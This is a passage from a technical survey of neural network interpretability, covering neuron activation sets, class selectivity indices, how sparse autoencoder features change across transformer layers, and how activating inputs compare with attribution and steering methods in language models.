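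A search of early layers for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations, found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on large numbers of unrelated word pairs. The top 20 examples for one such neuron, taken from a sample of 10 billion tokens, showed little of this variety, because 16 of them were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

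Several polysemantic neurons can together identify a compound word. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other word pairs, but those pairs differ between neurons, so the sum of the three activations is high only for "social security". This works well for word pairs because only one pair can end at a given token, so the neurons never have to represent two pairs at once.

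Some neurons in the middle layers detected the context of a whole passage. One was active on French text, another on patent documents. A third was active on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. Switching off the French neuron in the smallest model raised the model's loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, switching off a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

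Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that these neurons each detect exactly one thing. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the neurons for code do not fire on comments. A neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95 on their test data, but paper titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. Most of the rest were section titles, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

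Part of the trend with depth follows from the architecture. In Pythia models, the first MLP layer receives the token before attention has added information from the surrounding text, so its neurons can respond only to that token. A neuron there could not detect French in general, although it could detect words that exist only in French. Convolutional networks have a similar limit. In AlexNet, a channel in the first layer covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which is usually too small to show a whole object.

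### Class selectivity

Researchers who study image classifiers often ask how strongly a unit prefers one class of images. A common measure is the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used in 2018. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, give it as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

where $\mu_A$ is the unit's average activation on class *A*, the class with the highest average, and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its average activation on all other images. For a ReLU unit, the index is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if only images of class *A* activate the unit.

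Gale and colleagues measured this index in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. The average was 0.49 in the fifth convolutional layer and 0.84 and 0.85 in the two fully connected layers. The sharp increase coincides with the change in layer type, and the same study gives several reasons to doubt what the index measures, so the increase may not reflect a rise in class detection with depth.

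The index can be too high or too low. A unit that is active for only one image, a picture of a dog, has an index of 1 for dogs, the maximum, even though it doesn't respond to any other dog. A unit whose activation is high for every image, but slightly higher for one class, has an index close to 0 even if all its top images come from that class.

The network's most selective units were selective for more than one class. Gale and colleagues also computed the index for each unit's second-best class, and the averages were almost as high, at 0.46, 0.82 and 0.83. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among its top images.

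Much of the problem comes from the size of the activation set. Suppose a unit is either on or off, and is on for a share *p* of one class and a share *q* of all other images. Its index is (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*). With *p* = 10% and *q* = 0.5%, the index is 0.90. Yet the unit is off for 90% of the class, and if there are 1,000 classes of equal size, 98% of the images in its activation set come from the other 999. A unit that is on for half of the other images can't score above 0.33, even if it is on for the entire class.

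The score expected by chance also depends on set size. With 1,000 classes of 720 images each, a unit that is on for a random 1% of images will have an index of about 0.4 for its best class, because some class will happen to contain more of those images than average. A unit that is on for a random half of the images will have an index of about 0.06. These chance scores are too low to explain an average of 0.84 by themselves, but a layer with smaller activation sets will tend to score higher even if its units don't distinguish classes any better.

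The measures gave very different results for one unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, and its selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the sample. With a threshold of zero, the activation set contained 94% of the Monarch images and about 17% of all images, so fewer than 1% of its members were Monarchs. Gale and colleagues also looked for the best threshold between zero and the level that selected the top 60, and more than 99% of the images above it were still not Monarchs.

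That last figure is a harsh test, because Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the sample. Even if a unit was on for every Monarch and only 1% of the other images, 85% of its activation set would be images of other classes. Still, no hidden unit in the study came close to separating a class from the rest. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

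They also asked people whether artificial images that maximise a unit's activation showed a common object, animal or place. People said yes for 22% of the image panels in the fifth convolutional layer, 21% in the first fully connected layer and 71% in the output layer. The selectivity index rose steeply between the first two of these layers, but the share of recognisable objects did not, so the apparent change between layers depends on the measure. Geirhos and colleagues showed that optimised images can mislead, so these results are only modest evidence against a gradual build-up of object detectors.

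Researchers disagree about whether selective units matter to the network. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that units with a high selectivity index were not especially important for performance. A later experiment that year found that removing the most selective units tended to hurt the classes they were selective for more than other classes. Both findings can be true, because a unit may matter to one class out of 1,000 without much affecting overall accuracy. Gale and colleagues list Leavitt and Morcos, who published *Selectivity considered harmful* in 2020, among those who stress that networks spread representations over many units.

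### Abstract units with large activation sets

A more abstract unit can have a larger activation set than a less abstract one. For example, the French neuron detects something more abstract than the neuron for "substitutes" and activates on far more tokens. In a collection of French novels, it would activate on almost every token.

Whether activation sets grow or shrink with depth depends on how later units combine earlier ones. If a unit fires whenever any of several earlier units fires, its activation set contains all of theirs. If it fires only when all of them fire, its set lies within their intersection. Either kind of combination could make a unit more abstract, for example by having it respond to all the words for a dog, or to "bank" only where it means a river bank.

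Geva and colleagues observed that the number of active neurons per input fell towards layer 10, the same layer in which semantic patterns overtook shallow ones. This coincidence in one model is weak evidence that abstraction makes activation sets smaller, because set sizes also change from layer to layer in networks trained on random labels, where there are no meaningful classes to learn.

### Comparing features in adjacent layers

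All the evidence so far compares different units at different depths. To follow a particular activation set through the layers, researchers have to identify related units in neighbouring layers. They mostly do this with SAEs trained on the residual stream, the vector a transformer carries for each token. Each block's attention and MLP parts add their outputs to this vector, so a block can leave much of its content unchanged.

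Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared the features of existing SAEs for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of varied text through the model, and pass the residual stream at the start of each layer through that layer's SAE, which has 24,576 features.
2. Divide each feature's activation by the highest value it reaches on the dataset, and count the feature as active if the result is at least 0.2.
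3. For every pair of features in adjacent layers, count the tokens that activate both features and those that activate only one.
4. Calculate how similar the two features are.

They used Jaccard similarity and two measures that depend on direction. Let *U* be the activation set of the feature in the earlier layer, and *D* that of the feature in the later layer. Then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U|}$$

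These are the containment of *D* in *U* and of *U* in *D*. A necessity of 1 means the later feature never fires without the earlier one, and a sufficiency of 1 means the earlier feature never fires without the later one. The fourth measure was the ordinary correlation between activation values, which does not need the 0.2 cut-off.

Suppose U1 and U3 from the eight-input table were features in adjacent layers, with U1 in the earlier one. At 20% of each unit's maximum, the cut-offs are 0.4 and 1.0, and the activation sets are {b, c, d} and {c}. Necessity is 1, because the only input that activates U3 also activates U1. Sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 1/3, because U3 is narrower and responds to only one of the three inputs that activate U1.

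The relative cut-off allows for features with different activation scales, but makes each set depend on one extreme token. The number of tokens also matters, because most of the more than six billion pairs of features in adjacent layers rarely fire together. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together on ten tokens or fewer, and Balcells and colleagues treated these pairs as unrelated. When they recalculated the correlations with 100 million tokens, the values changed by only 0.0002 on average. But since most pairs are unrelated, this small average is weak evidence that the correlations between the few related pairs are stable.

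### How many features carry over

Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. One feature, for words such as "panic", had close matches in every layer from 0 to 5. But more than half of the features at each layer either appeared (had no such match in the layer before) or disappeared (had none in the layer after), and this share rose to 80% in later layers. The team suggests that the early layers build up features for later use and that the model then drops them.

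How much turnover this represents depends on the cut-off. If two on/off features are rarely active and one's activation set lies inside the other's, their correlation is roughly the square root of the ratio of the sets' sizes. A correlation of 0.95 therefore requires the smaller set to be at least 90% as large as the larger one. If a feature for dogs stops responding to a few unusual breeds and its activation set shrinks by 15%, the method counts one feature as gone and another as new. If the feature splits into two equal halves, each half has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the original.

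The choice of 0.95 also rests on a person's judgement. An experimenter looked at pairs of features with automatic descriptions and searched for the correlation at which the two features seemed to mean the same thing. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, which were often inaccurate. One said that a feature detects words related to padding or cushioning, when it actually detects the words "pad" and "pads". The feature's match in the next layer had a correlation of 0.99 with it but a quite different description. Such mistakes could make equivalent features look different, and so push the cut-off too high. The method can also help find these mistakes, since nearly identical activations with unrelated descriptions suggest that at least one description is wrong.

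### Features that resemble AND and OR

When a later feature has high necessity with two earlier features, it almost never fires unless both are active, which suggests an AND. Its activation set lies almost entirely within the intersection of theirs. In GPT-2 small, a feature for mentions of Estonia had a necessity of at least 0.999 with each of two earlier features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. Both earlier features were therefore active on at least 99.8% of the tokens that activated the later one.

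High sufficiency suggests that a later feature acts as an OR, firing when any of several earlier features fires. For example, a feature for the word "Life" fired almost every time either of two earlier features did. One detected organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other detected names such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

Neither measure is enough to establish a logic gate. In a true AND, the later feature must also fire whenever both earlier features do, but necessity is unaffected by tokens on which the later feature is off. The Estonia feature could therefore fire on only a small part of the set where both earlier features fire. Likewise, a true OR requires the later feature to be off when both earlier features are off. Comparing the later feature's activation set with the whole intersection or union, for example by Jaccard similarity, would test both conditions. Very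 broad earlier features are a further risk, because their activation sets contain most other sets by chance.

Balcells and colleagues also grouped related features across several layers with an algorithm that finds densely connected parts of a network. In some groups, features became more specialised in later layers. For example, a feature in layer 2 fired on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while one in layer 4 fired on evidence in court. The team's summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, reports that the later features detect the word in mutually exclusive contexts. Unlike the French neuron's activation set, these sets shrink as their content depends more on context. However, the examples are hand-picked, and the researchers say they have no theory of how features specialise.

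### Correlation and cause

Two features can fire on the same tokens without one causing the other. To test for causation, Balcells and colleagues set an earlier feature to zero, rebuilt the residual stream without it, and measured how much the later feature's activation changed. An SAE never reproduces the residual stream exactly, so they added the SAE's original error back in, because the error could otherwise have changed the later features.

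Among feature pairs sampled across the full range of each similarity measure, the average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, but the relation was weak, and weakest for Jaccard similarity. It is therefore reasonable to look for a causal link between features whose activation sets overlap heavily, but the overlap is not evidence of one.

The check may sometimes understate the link. If two earlier features can each trigger the later one, removing only one has no effect, because the other still triggers it. The effects were also measured in raw activation units, although typical activations differ widely between features. A change of the same size could switch off one feature completely and barely affect another, which would weaken any measured relation between similarity and effect.

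### Matching features by their weights

Comparing activations takes millions of tokens. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduces SAE Match, a method that instead matches features by their weights. Each SAE feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the rebuilt residual stream when active. If two layers represent something in the same direction, the corresponding decoder vectors should be similar. SAE Match pairs the features of two layers one to one to minimize the total squared distance between their weights.

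Differences in scale complicate matching features across layers. Residual stream vectors get longer from layer to layer, but the decoder vectors in the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used have similar lengths in every layer. The growth appears instead in each feature's activation threshold θ, a learned value that the feature's score must exceed before the feature becomes nonzero. Balagansky and colleagues divide each feature's encoder weights by θ and multiply its decoder weights by θ. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but sets every threshold to 1 and makes the length of each decoder vector reflect how much the feature adds when it switches on. The rescaling improved the matches.

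They tested the method on Gemma 2, using a language model to judge whether matched features had descriptions with the same meaning. Almost none did in the first layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. The rate at which matched features fired together followed a similar pattern, but did not fall to zero in the early layers. The researchers' main explanation is that the early SAEs differ widely in how many features they activate per input, which is a property of the SAEs and not of the model. They also suggest that early features may be more polysemantic and so harder to describe.

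Another problem with one-to-one matching is that it pairs every feature with one in the next layer, even if nothing there resembles it. The only sign of a poor match is then a large distance between the weights. The method also can't represent a feature splitting into several, because it can match the original to only one of them.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped this restriction and let several features share a match. They also traced where features come from within a layer. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they searched for the most similar decoder vector in each of three places: the residual stream before the layer, the attention output, and the MLP output. A feature with a close match only in the earlier residual stream probably passed through the layer. If the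 only close match is in the attention or MLP output, the layer probably created the feature. A feature with close matches in both the earlier residual stream and one of these outputs probably existed before the layer and was changed by it. Some features have no close match in any of the three places.

To check this against activations, they looked at which of a feature's three matches were active on the same token, using features in Gemma 2 2B and four kinds of text. In roughly the first six layers, many active features had no active match. From layer 16, the share of features that came from the earlier residual stream alone began to rise, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features.

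This appears to contradict the results for GPT-2 small, where turnover was highest in the later layers. The two studies use different models and SAEs, and they also count features differently. Balcells and colleagues count every feature once, while Laptev and colleagues count a feature each time it is active, which gives common features more weight. If common features persist across layers while rare ones appear and disappear, both results could hold in the same model. The studies also use very different standards for matching features between layers. A poodle feature that follows a dog feature with a similar direction would count as carried over in the Gemma study, because the dog feature is active too, but as new in the GPT-2 study.

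In the Gemma study, Laptev and colleagues also tested causation by removing the matched feature from the residual stream, or from the attention or MLP output, and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. They also measured the drop in the later feature's activation as a share of its original value, which avoids the problem of different scales. The drop was smaller when the later feature had more than one active match, so, as in GPT-2 small, a feature often has several causes.

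### One SAE for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoid matching features between layers by training a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers. Each feature then has the same weights at every layer, so the researcher only needs to record the layers at which it is active. They trained these SAEs mainly on Pythia models and allowed 32 active features per token at each layer.

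They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in the layers after it. Over 10 million tokens, most features were indeed active at several layers. But on a single token, a feature was often active at only one, and that layer could differ from token to token. To measure this, they treated a feature's activations across the layers as a probability distribution. If $h_\ell$ is the feature's activation at layer ℓ for a given token, the probability of that layer is

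$$P(\ell) = \frac{h_\ell}{\sum_{m} h_m}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. When Lawson and colleagues pooled all tokens, the variance was about 100 times as large as for a single token.

The same feature can have different activation sets at different layers. Suppose a feature has the same direction at layers 3 and 4 but fires on tokens *a* and *b* at layer 3 and on *c* and *d* at layer 4. Matching by weights would count it as one feature. Comparing activations would count it as two, because the Jaccard similarity of the two activation sets is zero. Neither result is wrong, because the first method compares directions and the second compares the inputs that activate the feature.

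Part of the effect may come from the limit of 32 active features. A feature whose score stays the same switches off at the next layer if enough other features score higher. In larger models, the residual streams of adjacent layers were more alike, and features were active at more layers per token.

If a feature's direction rotates between layers, a shared SAE needs a separate feature for each direction. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with existing transformations that convert each layer's vectors to the form used in the last layer. The results changed little, so the kind of rotation these transformations can undo is probably not the main reason features are active in so few layers.

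The table applies the three approaches to four possible changes between layers.

| Change | Comparing activations | Matching by weights | One shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same inputs, new direction** | finds a match | finds no match | two features |
| **Same direction, other inputs** | finds no match | finds a match | one feature, active on different tokens at each layer |
| **The set shrinks to a part of itself** | low Jaccard similarity, but high necessity | finds a match only if the direction stays similar | one feature on fewer tokens, or a new one |
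| **The next SAE fails to learn the feature** | the feature seems to vanish | the feature seems to vanish, or gets a wrong partner | can't happen between layers, but the SAE may miss the feature everywhere |

### Features that seem to vanish

If a feature has no counterpart in the next layer, the model may have stopped representing it, or the next SAE may have failed to learn it. To tell these apart, Balcells and colleagues selected features that had a necessity below 0.4 with every feature in the next layer. For tokens that activated such a feature, they took the next SAE's error, which is the part of the residual stream that it can't rebuild, and measured how far this error points in the feature's direction. If the model still represented the feature and the SAE had missed it, the error should point further in that direction when the feature is more active.

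They saw no sign of this and concluded that the features no longer exist in the next layer, possibly because they have split or merged. The test doesn't establish that the features are gone, because the error contains only what the next SAE leaves out. If several of that SAE's features together reconstruct the old direction, none of it remains in the error, although the information is still there. The test would also miss a feature that had moved to a new direction.

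Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction stays present unless a later layer cancels it. Many of these features therefore seem more likely to have split or merged than to have disappeared completely, but the test can't show how often each occurs.

Some of the turnover may have nothing to do with depth. In the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used, most types of SAE recovered fewer than a tenth of the true directions, so two SAEs could easily learn different features from the same vectors. Training two SAEs on the same layer from different random starting weights and comparing them by the same rules would show how much turnover occurs without a change in depth. Only turnover above that level would be evidence that the model itself had changed what it represents.

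## Does analysing activation sets add to feature attribution?

An activation set shows which inputs turn a unit on, whereas feature attribution scores contributions to a particular output. Two units can have the same attributions and very different activation sets, and a unit can be on for many inputs without affecting any output. Each method therefore provides information that the other doesn't. How much researchers gain by adding activation sets to attributions is less clear, because most experiments compare activating inputs with effects on the output and don't test the combination.

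### Attribution to input features and to internal units

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes attribution as giving input features credit or blame for their impact on a prediction. For an image, the result is usually a saliency map with one score per pixel. A feature's coefficient in a linear model describes its effect on the output for every input, but in a deep network the same pixel can raise the output for one image and lower it for another. Researchers therefore usually compute attributions for one input at a time.

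Many methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output *F* changes when an input feature changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this by the feature's value:

$$a_i(\mathbf{x}) = x_i\, \frac{\partial F(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input **x**′, such as a black image, to the actual input **x**:

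$$\text{IG}_i(\mathbf{x}) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all input features add up to the difference between *F*(**x**) and *F*(**x**′). The method takes more computation than gradient times input because it calculates the gradient at several points along the line.

Researchers can apply the same formulas to internal units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compute two scores for each MLP neuron in a language model. If *u* is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the vector of input token *i*, and $y_j$ the score the model gives to a possible next token *j*, these are

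$$\text{input attribution}_i = \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}, \qquad \text{output contribution}_j = u\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial u}$$

The input attribution shows which tokens made the neuron fire in one text. Like the activation set, it describes how the input affects the neuron. The output contribution describes how the neuron affects the output, which an activation set does not show.

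### Units with the same attribution

Suppose a network has two input values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each can be 0, 1 or 2. There are nine possible inputs. Two of the network's units are

$$P = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad R = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$$

P is on for every input except (0, 0), and R is on only for (2, 2). At (2, 2), both units have a gradient of 1 for each input value, so gradient times input gives them the same scores, 2 for each value.

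Integrated gradients from (0, 0) distinguishes P from R. The gradient of P is 1 along the whole line from (0, 0) to (2, 2), so each input value scores 2 × 1 = 2. R switches on only in the last quarter of the line, when the sum passes 3, so each value scores 2 × ¼ = 0.5.

But a lower score doesn't always mean a smaller activation set. A third unit, Q = ReLU(0.25$x_1$ + 0.25$x_2$), has the same integrated gradients as R but is on for the same eight inputs as P. The table shows all three units at (2, 2), with a score for each input value.

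| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8/9 |
| **R** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1/9 |
| **Q** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8/9 |

The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (2, 1), where the sum is already 3, integrated gradients again gives P and R the same scores, 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

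For units this simple, a researcher could work out the activation region from a single input. The gradient at (2, 2) gives the weights, and the activation then gives the bias. For example, R has weights of 1 and 1 and an activation of 1, so its bias is 1 − 4 = −3. This doesn't work for deeper units, because their gradient can change wherever an earlier unit switches on or off.

Computing each unit's gradient at all nine inputs would also reveal the activation sets, because the gradient is non-zero exactly where the unit is on. Part of the advantage of activation sets therefore comes from using many inputs, which attribution can do too.

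### Units that fire without affecting the output

If the network's output is *y* = P + 0 · R, R still has the activation set {(2, 2)}, but it contributes nothing to the output for any input. R would raise the output if its outgoing weight were 1 and lower it if the weight were −1, but its activation set would stay the same.

A unit can also affect the output on only part of its activation set. Suppose *y* = ReLU(P − 2). Eight inputs activate P, but *y* is positive only for (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). For the other five, setting P to zero would not change *y*.

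With a threshold of zero, a ReLU unit's activation set contains every input on which the unit contributes to the output, because the contribution formula multiplies by the activation. The set may also contain many inputs on which the unit contributes nothing.

A contribution of zero doesn't prove that a unit has no effect. Suppose *y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − P), which rises with P until it reaches 1, then stays there. At (2, 2), where P is 4, a small change in P doesn't change *y*, so the gradient and the contribution are both zero. Yet setting P to zero would lower *y* from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this error by averaging the gradient as P rises from 0 to 4. The average is ¼, and multiplying it by the change in P gives 4 × ¼ = 1, the full effect.

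### Choosing examples by relevance

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) ranks example images by relevance instead of activation, because a unit can be strongly active on inputs where it matters little. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score for one class, divides it among the units of the previous layer according to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. This gives each channel a relevance score. The images on which a channel is most relevant to a class become its examples for that class.

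The team also produces a separate saliency map for each channel by letting relevance flow back only through that channel. An ordinary map adds all channels together, so it shows where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the bird's head, which has a black eye and a red stripe. The map did not show whether their colour or shape mattered.

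The maps and examples for single channels were more specific. One relevant channel had examples with red spots, another with black eyes, and two with dotted textures. The red and black channels were relevant mainly at the head, and the dotted ones on the body. Adding up each channel's relevance showed that a dotted texture was the most important feature for this prediction, although the ordinary map drew attention to the head. The names still come from people looking at the examples, so the names could be wrong in the same ways as any other description of top examples.

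Ranking images by activation gives a channel one list of examples, while ranking them by relevance can give it a different list for each class. Relevance rankings are therefore better for explaining a particular prediction, but they can hide part of the activation set. For example, if a channel responds to both fur and carpets, its most relevant images for the class "dog" may all show fur. A researcher who saw only those images would not expect that switching the channel off could affect how the network classifies pictures of carpets.

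### Describing features by their effects

For language models, researchers have tested whether activating inputs or output effects lead to better descriptions. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had a language model describe units from three kinds of evidence:

- texts that strongly activate the unit
- the tokens that the unit's direction promotes or suppresses most when multiplied by the model's output weights, a technique called the logit lens
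- the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers set the unit's activation to a high value on 32 random prompts

The last two aren't strictly feature attribution, because they don't score contributions to a particular output. But they measure the effects that activation sets leave out. The units were 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

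Each description had to pass two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random units. A judge model then had to pick the texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

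Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and those based on output effects did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combination improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%. For the Llama neurons, however, a more elaborate method scored highest on the input test. It wrote several descriptions from activating texts and kept the one that best predicted the activations.

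One feature shows why the combination can help. It fires mainly on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. The feature probably helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but neither fact alone would suggest this.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two descriptions by hand for each of 100 SAE features, one based on the activating texts and one on the logit lens, using only descriptions that passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the logit lens gave a more general version of the same concept, and for another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Activating inputs and output effects therefore often agree, but not often enough for one to replace the other.

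The tests are fairly lenient. A description passes the input test if its sentences activate the unit more on average, even if most of the unit's activation set has nothing to do with the description. The combined descriptions are also longer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description may pass the input test more easily because its sentences are more likely to contain at least one activating token.

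Output effects can also help researchers find activation sets. The team selected 1,850 Gemma-2 features that had appeared dead in an earlier sample and built prompts from the tokens linked to each feature's output effects. These prompts activated 576 of the features (31%). In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. The figures don't show how many features random tokens would have activated, so it is unclear how much the output effects contributed to the search.

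### Input and output features in steering

Steering means changing a unit's activation to push a model's text towards a concept. Researchers often choose which SAE feature to steer with by looking at what activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tested whether this is a good way to choose.

They first used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that each feature promotes most, the set *L*. They also collected between 20 and 100 texts that strongly activated the feature and took the most activating token from each, the set *T*. The feature's input score is the share of these activating tokens that the feature also promotes:

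$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly raised the feature's activation. They then measured how likely the model was to produce a token from *L* next. If *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token from *L*, *r* is its rank among all tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

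$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

compared with the model's normal prediction.

They scored 100 features per layer in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of each network, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the reverse was true. In the layers between, both scores were low.

Two features show the difference. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and had an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

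An input score of zero means only that the tokens that activate a feature differ from the tokens it promotes. The activation set can still have a pattern. For example, a feature that fires on "her long blond" and promotes "hair" would have a clear activation set but score zero. This fits the finding by Geva and colleagues that some neurons in upper layers are easier to describe by the next word than by the text so far.

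Filtering by output score improved steering. Without a filter, generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's promoted set, *L*. When only features with an output score of at least 0.9 were kept, the average rose to 1.1 to 1.4. Keeping the same number of random features did not significantly improve steering. Choosing later layers doesn't fully explain the gain either, since unfiltered features there averaged about 0.8 tokens. The test is partly circular, however, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from *L*.

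AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, gives a more independent result. The table shows scores for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| **SAE steering, as AxBench reported it** | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| **SAE steering by Arad and colleagues, no filter** | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| **The same, output score of at least 0.1** | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| **Asking the model in the prompt** | 1.075 | 1.072 |

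Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which fits a comparison with AxBench's own figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the gain must come from other differences between the two set-ups. Filtering also leaves out concepts whose features fail, so the averages don't cover the same concepts. The result still supports checking a feature's effect before using it for steering, even if its activation set matches the concept perfectly.

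An older study found more agreement between responses and influence. In *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) made 50 slightly noisy copies of an image. They then selected one set of neurons whose activations correlated with the network's output across the copies, and another set that were active and varied little. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets rose as the network became more accurate during training. But the study used a single network that recognised people, and a correlation with the output doesn't show that a neuron influences it.

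### Finding circuits by attribution

Attribution can also reduce the number of units that researchers have to describe. In their study of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent". They applied integrated gradients to each neuron's activation instead of to the input. If *v*(*x*) is the activation on one opening and *v*(*x*′) the activation on the other, the attribution is

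$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v = v(x') + \alpha\,(v(x) - v(x'))}\, d\alpha$$

where *m* is how much the model prefers the correct verb form to the incorrect one. A neuron that fires equally on both openings gets a score of zero, however strongly it fires. A neuron with an activation of 3 on the plural and 1 on the singular can get a high score. At a threshold of zero, both neurons have both openings in their activation sets, so the sets wouldn't show which neuron distinguishes singular from plural.

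The team chose neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. To check a selection, they replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference remained. They also did the reverse, replacing only the selected neurons. A circuit of around 100 neurons was enough to control the verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both checks. The team got these results with RelP, a variant of attribution that treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier for a given input. RelP needs one backward pass, while the team's version of integrated gradients needed ten.

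Attribution shows which neurons matter but not what they detect, so Arora and colleagues used descriptions based on the texts that activate them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and attribution selected 257 neurons. From these, they picked by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including ones for Texas, Dallas and saying the name of a capital.

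They then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the word "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. They also tested one neuron described as activating on "is" in text about state capitals. For most of the 50 such questions tested, changing that neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

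The activating texts helped by giving the researchers a testable guess about each neuron. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, which partly explains why the groups are tidy. The other 234 neurons also had high attributions. The researchers could test whether the descriptions helped them find influential neurons, or only name them, by steering groups of 23 neurons drawn from the 257 without looking at their descriptions.

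In *ADAG*, the same team based descriptions on attributions instead of activating texts. They argue that top-activating examples have a "locality bias", because these examples mark the token where a neuron fires, but the cause may be much earlier in the text. To measure this, they computed input attributions for the top examples of 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers. The effects were often distant too. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the prediction itself.

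The new system grouped the neurons for the questions about capitals into 64 clusters and described each from its attributions. Switching off most clusters had little effect on the answer about Dallas, but switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

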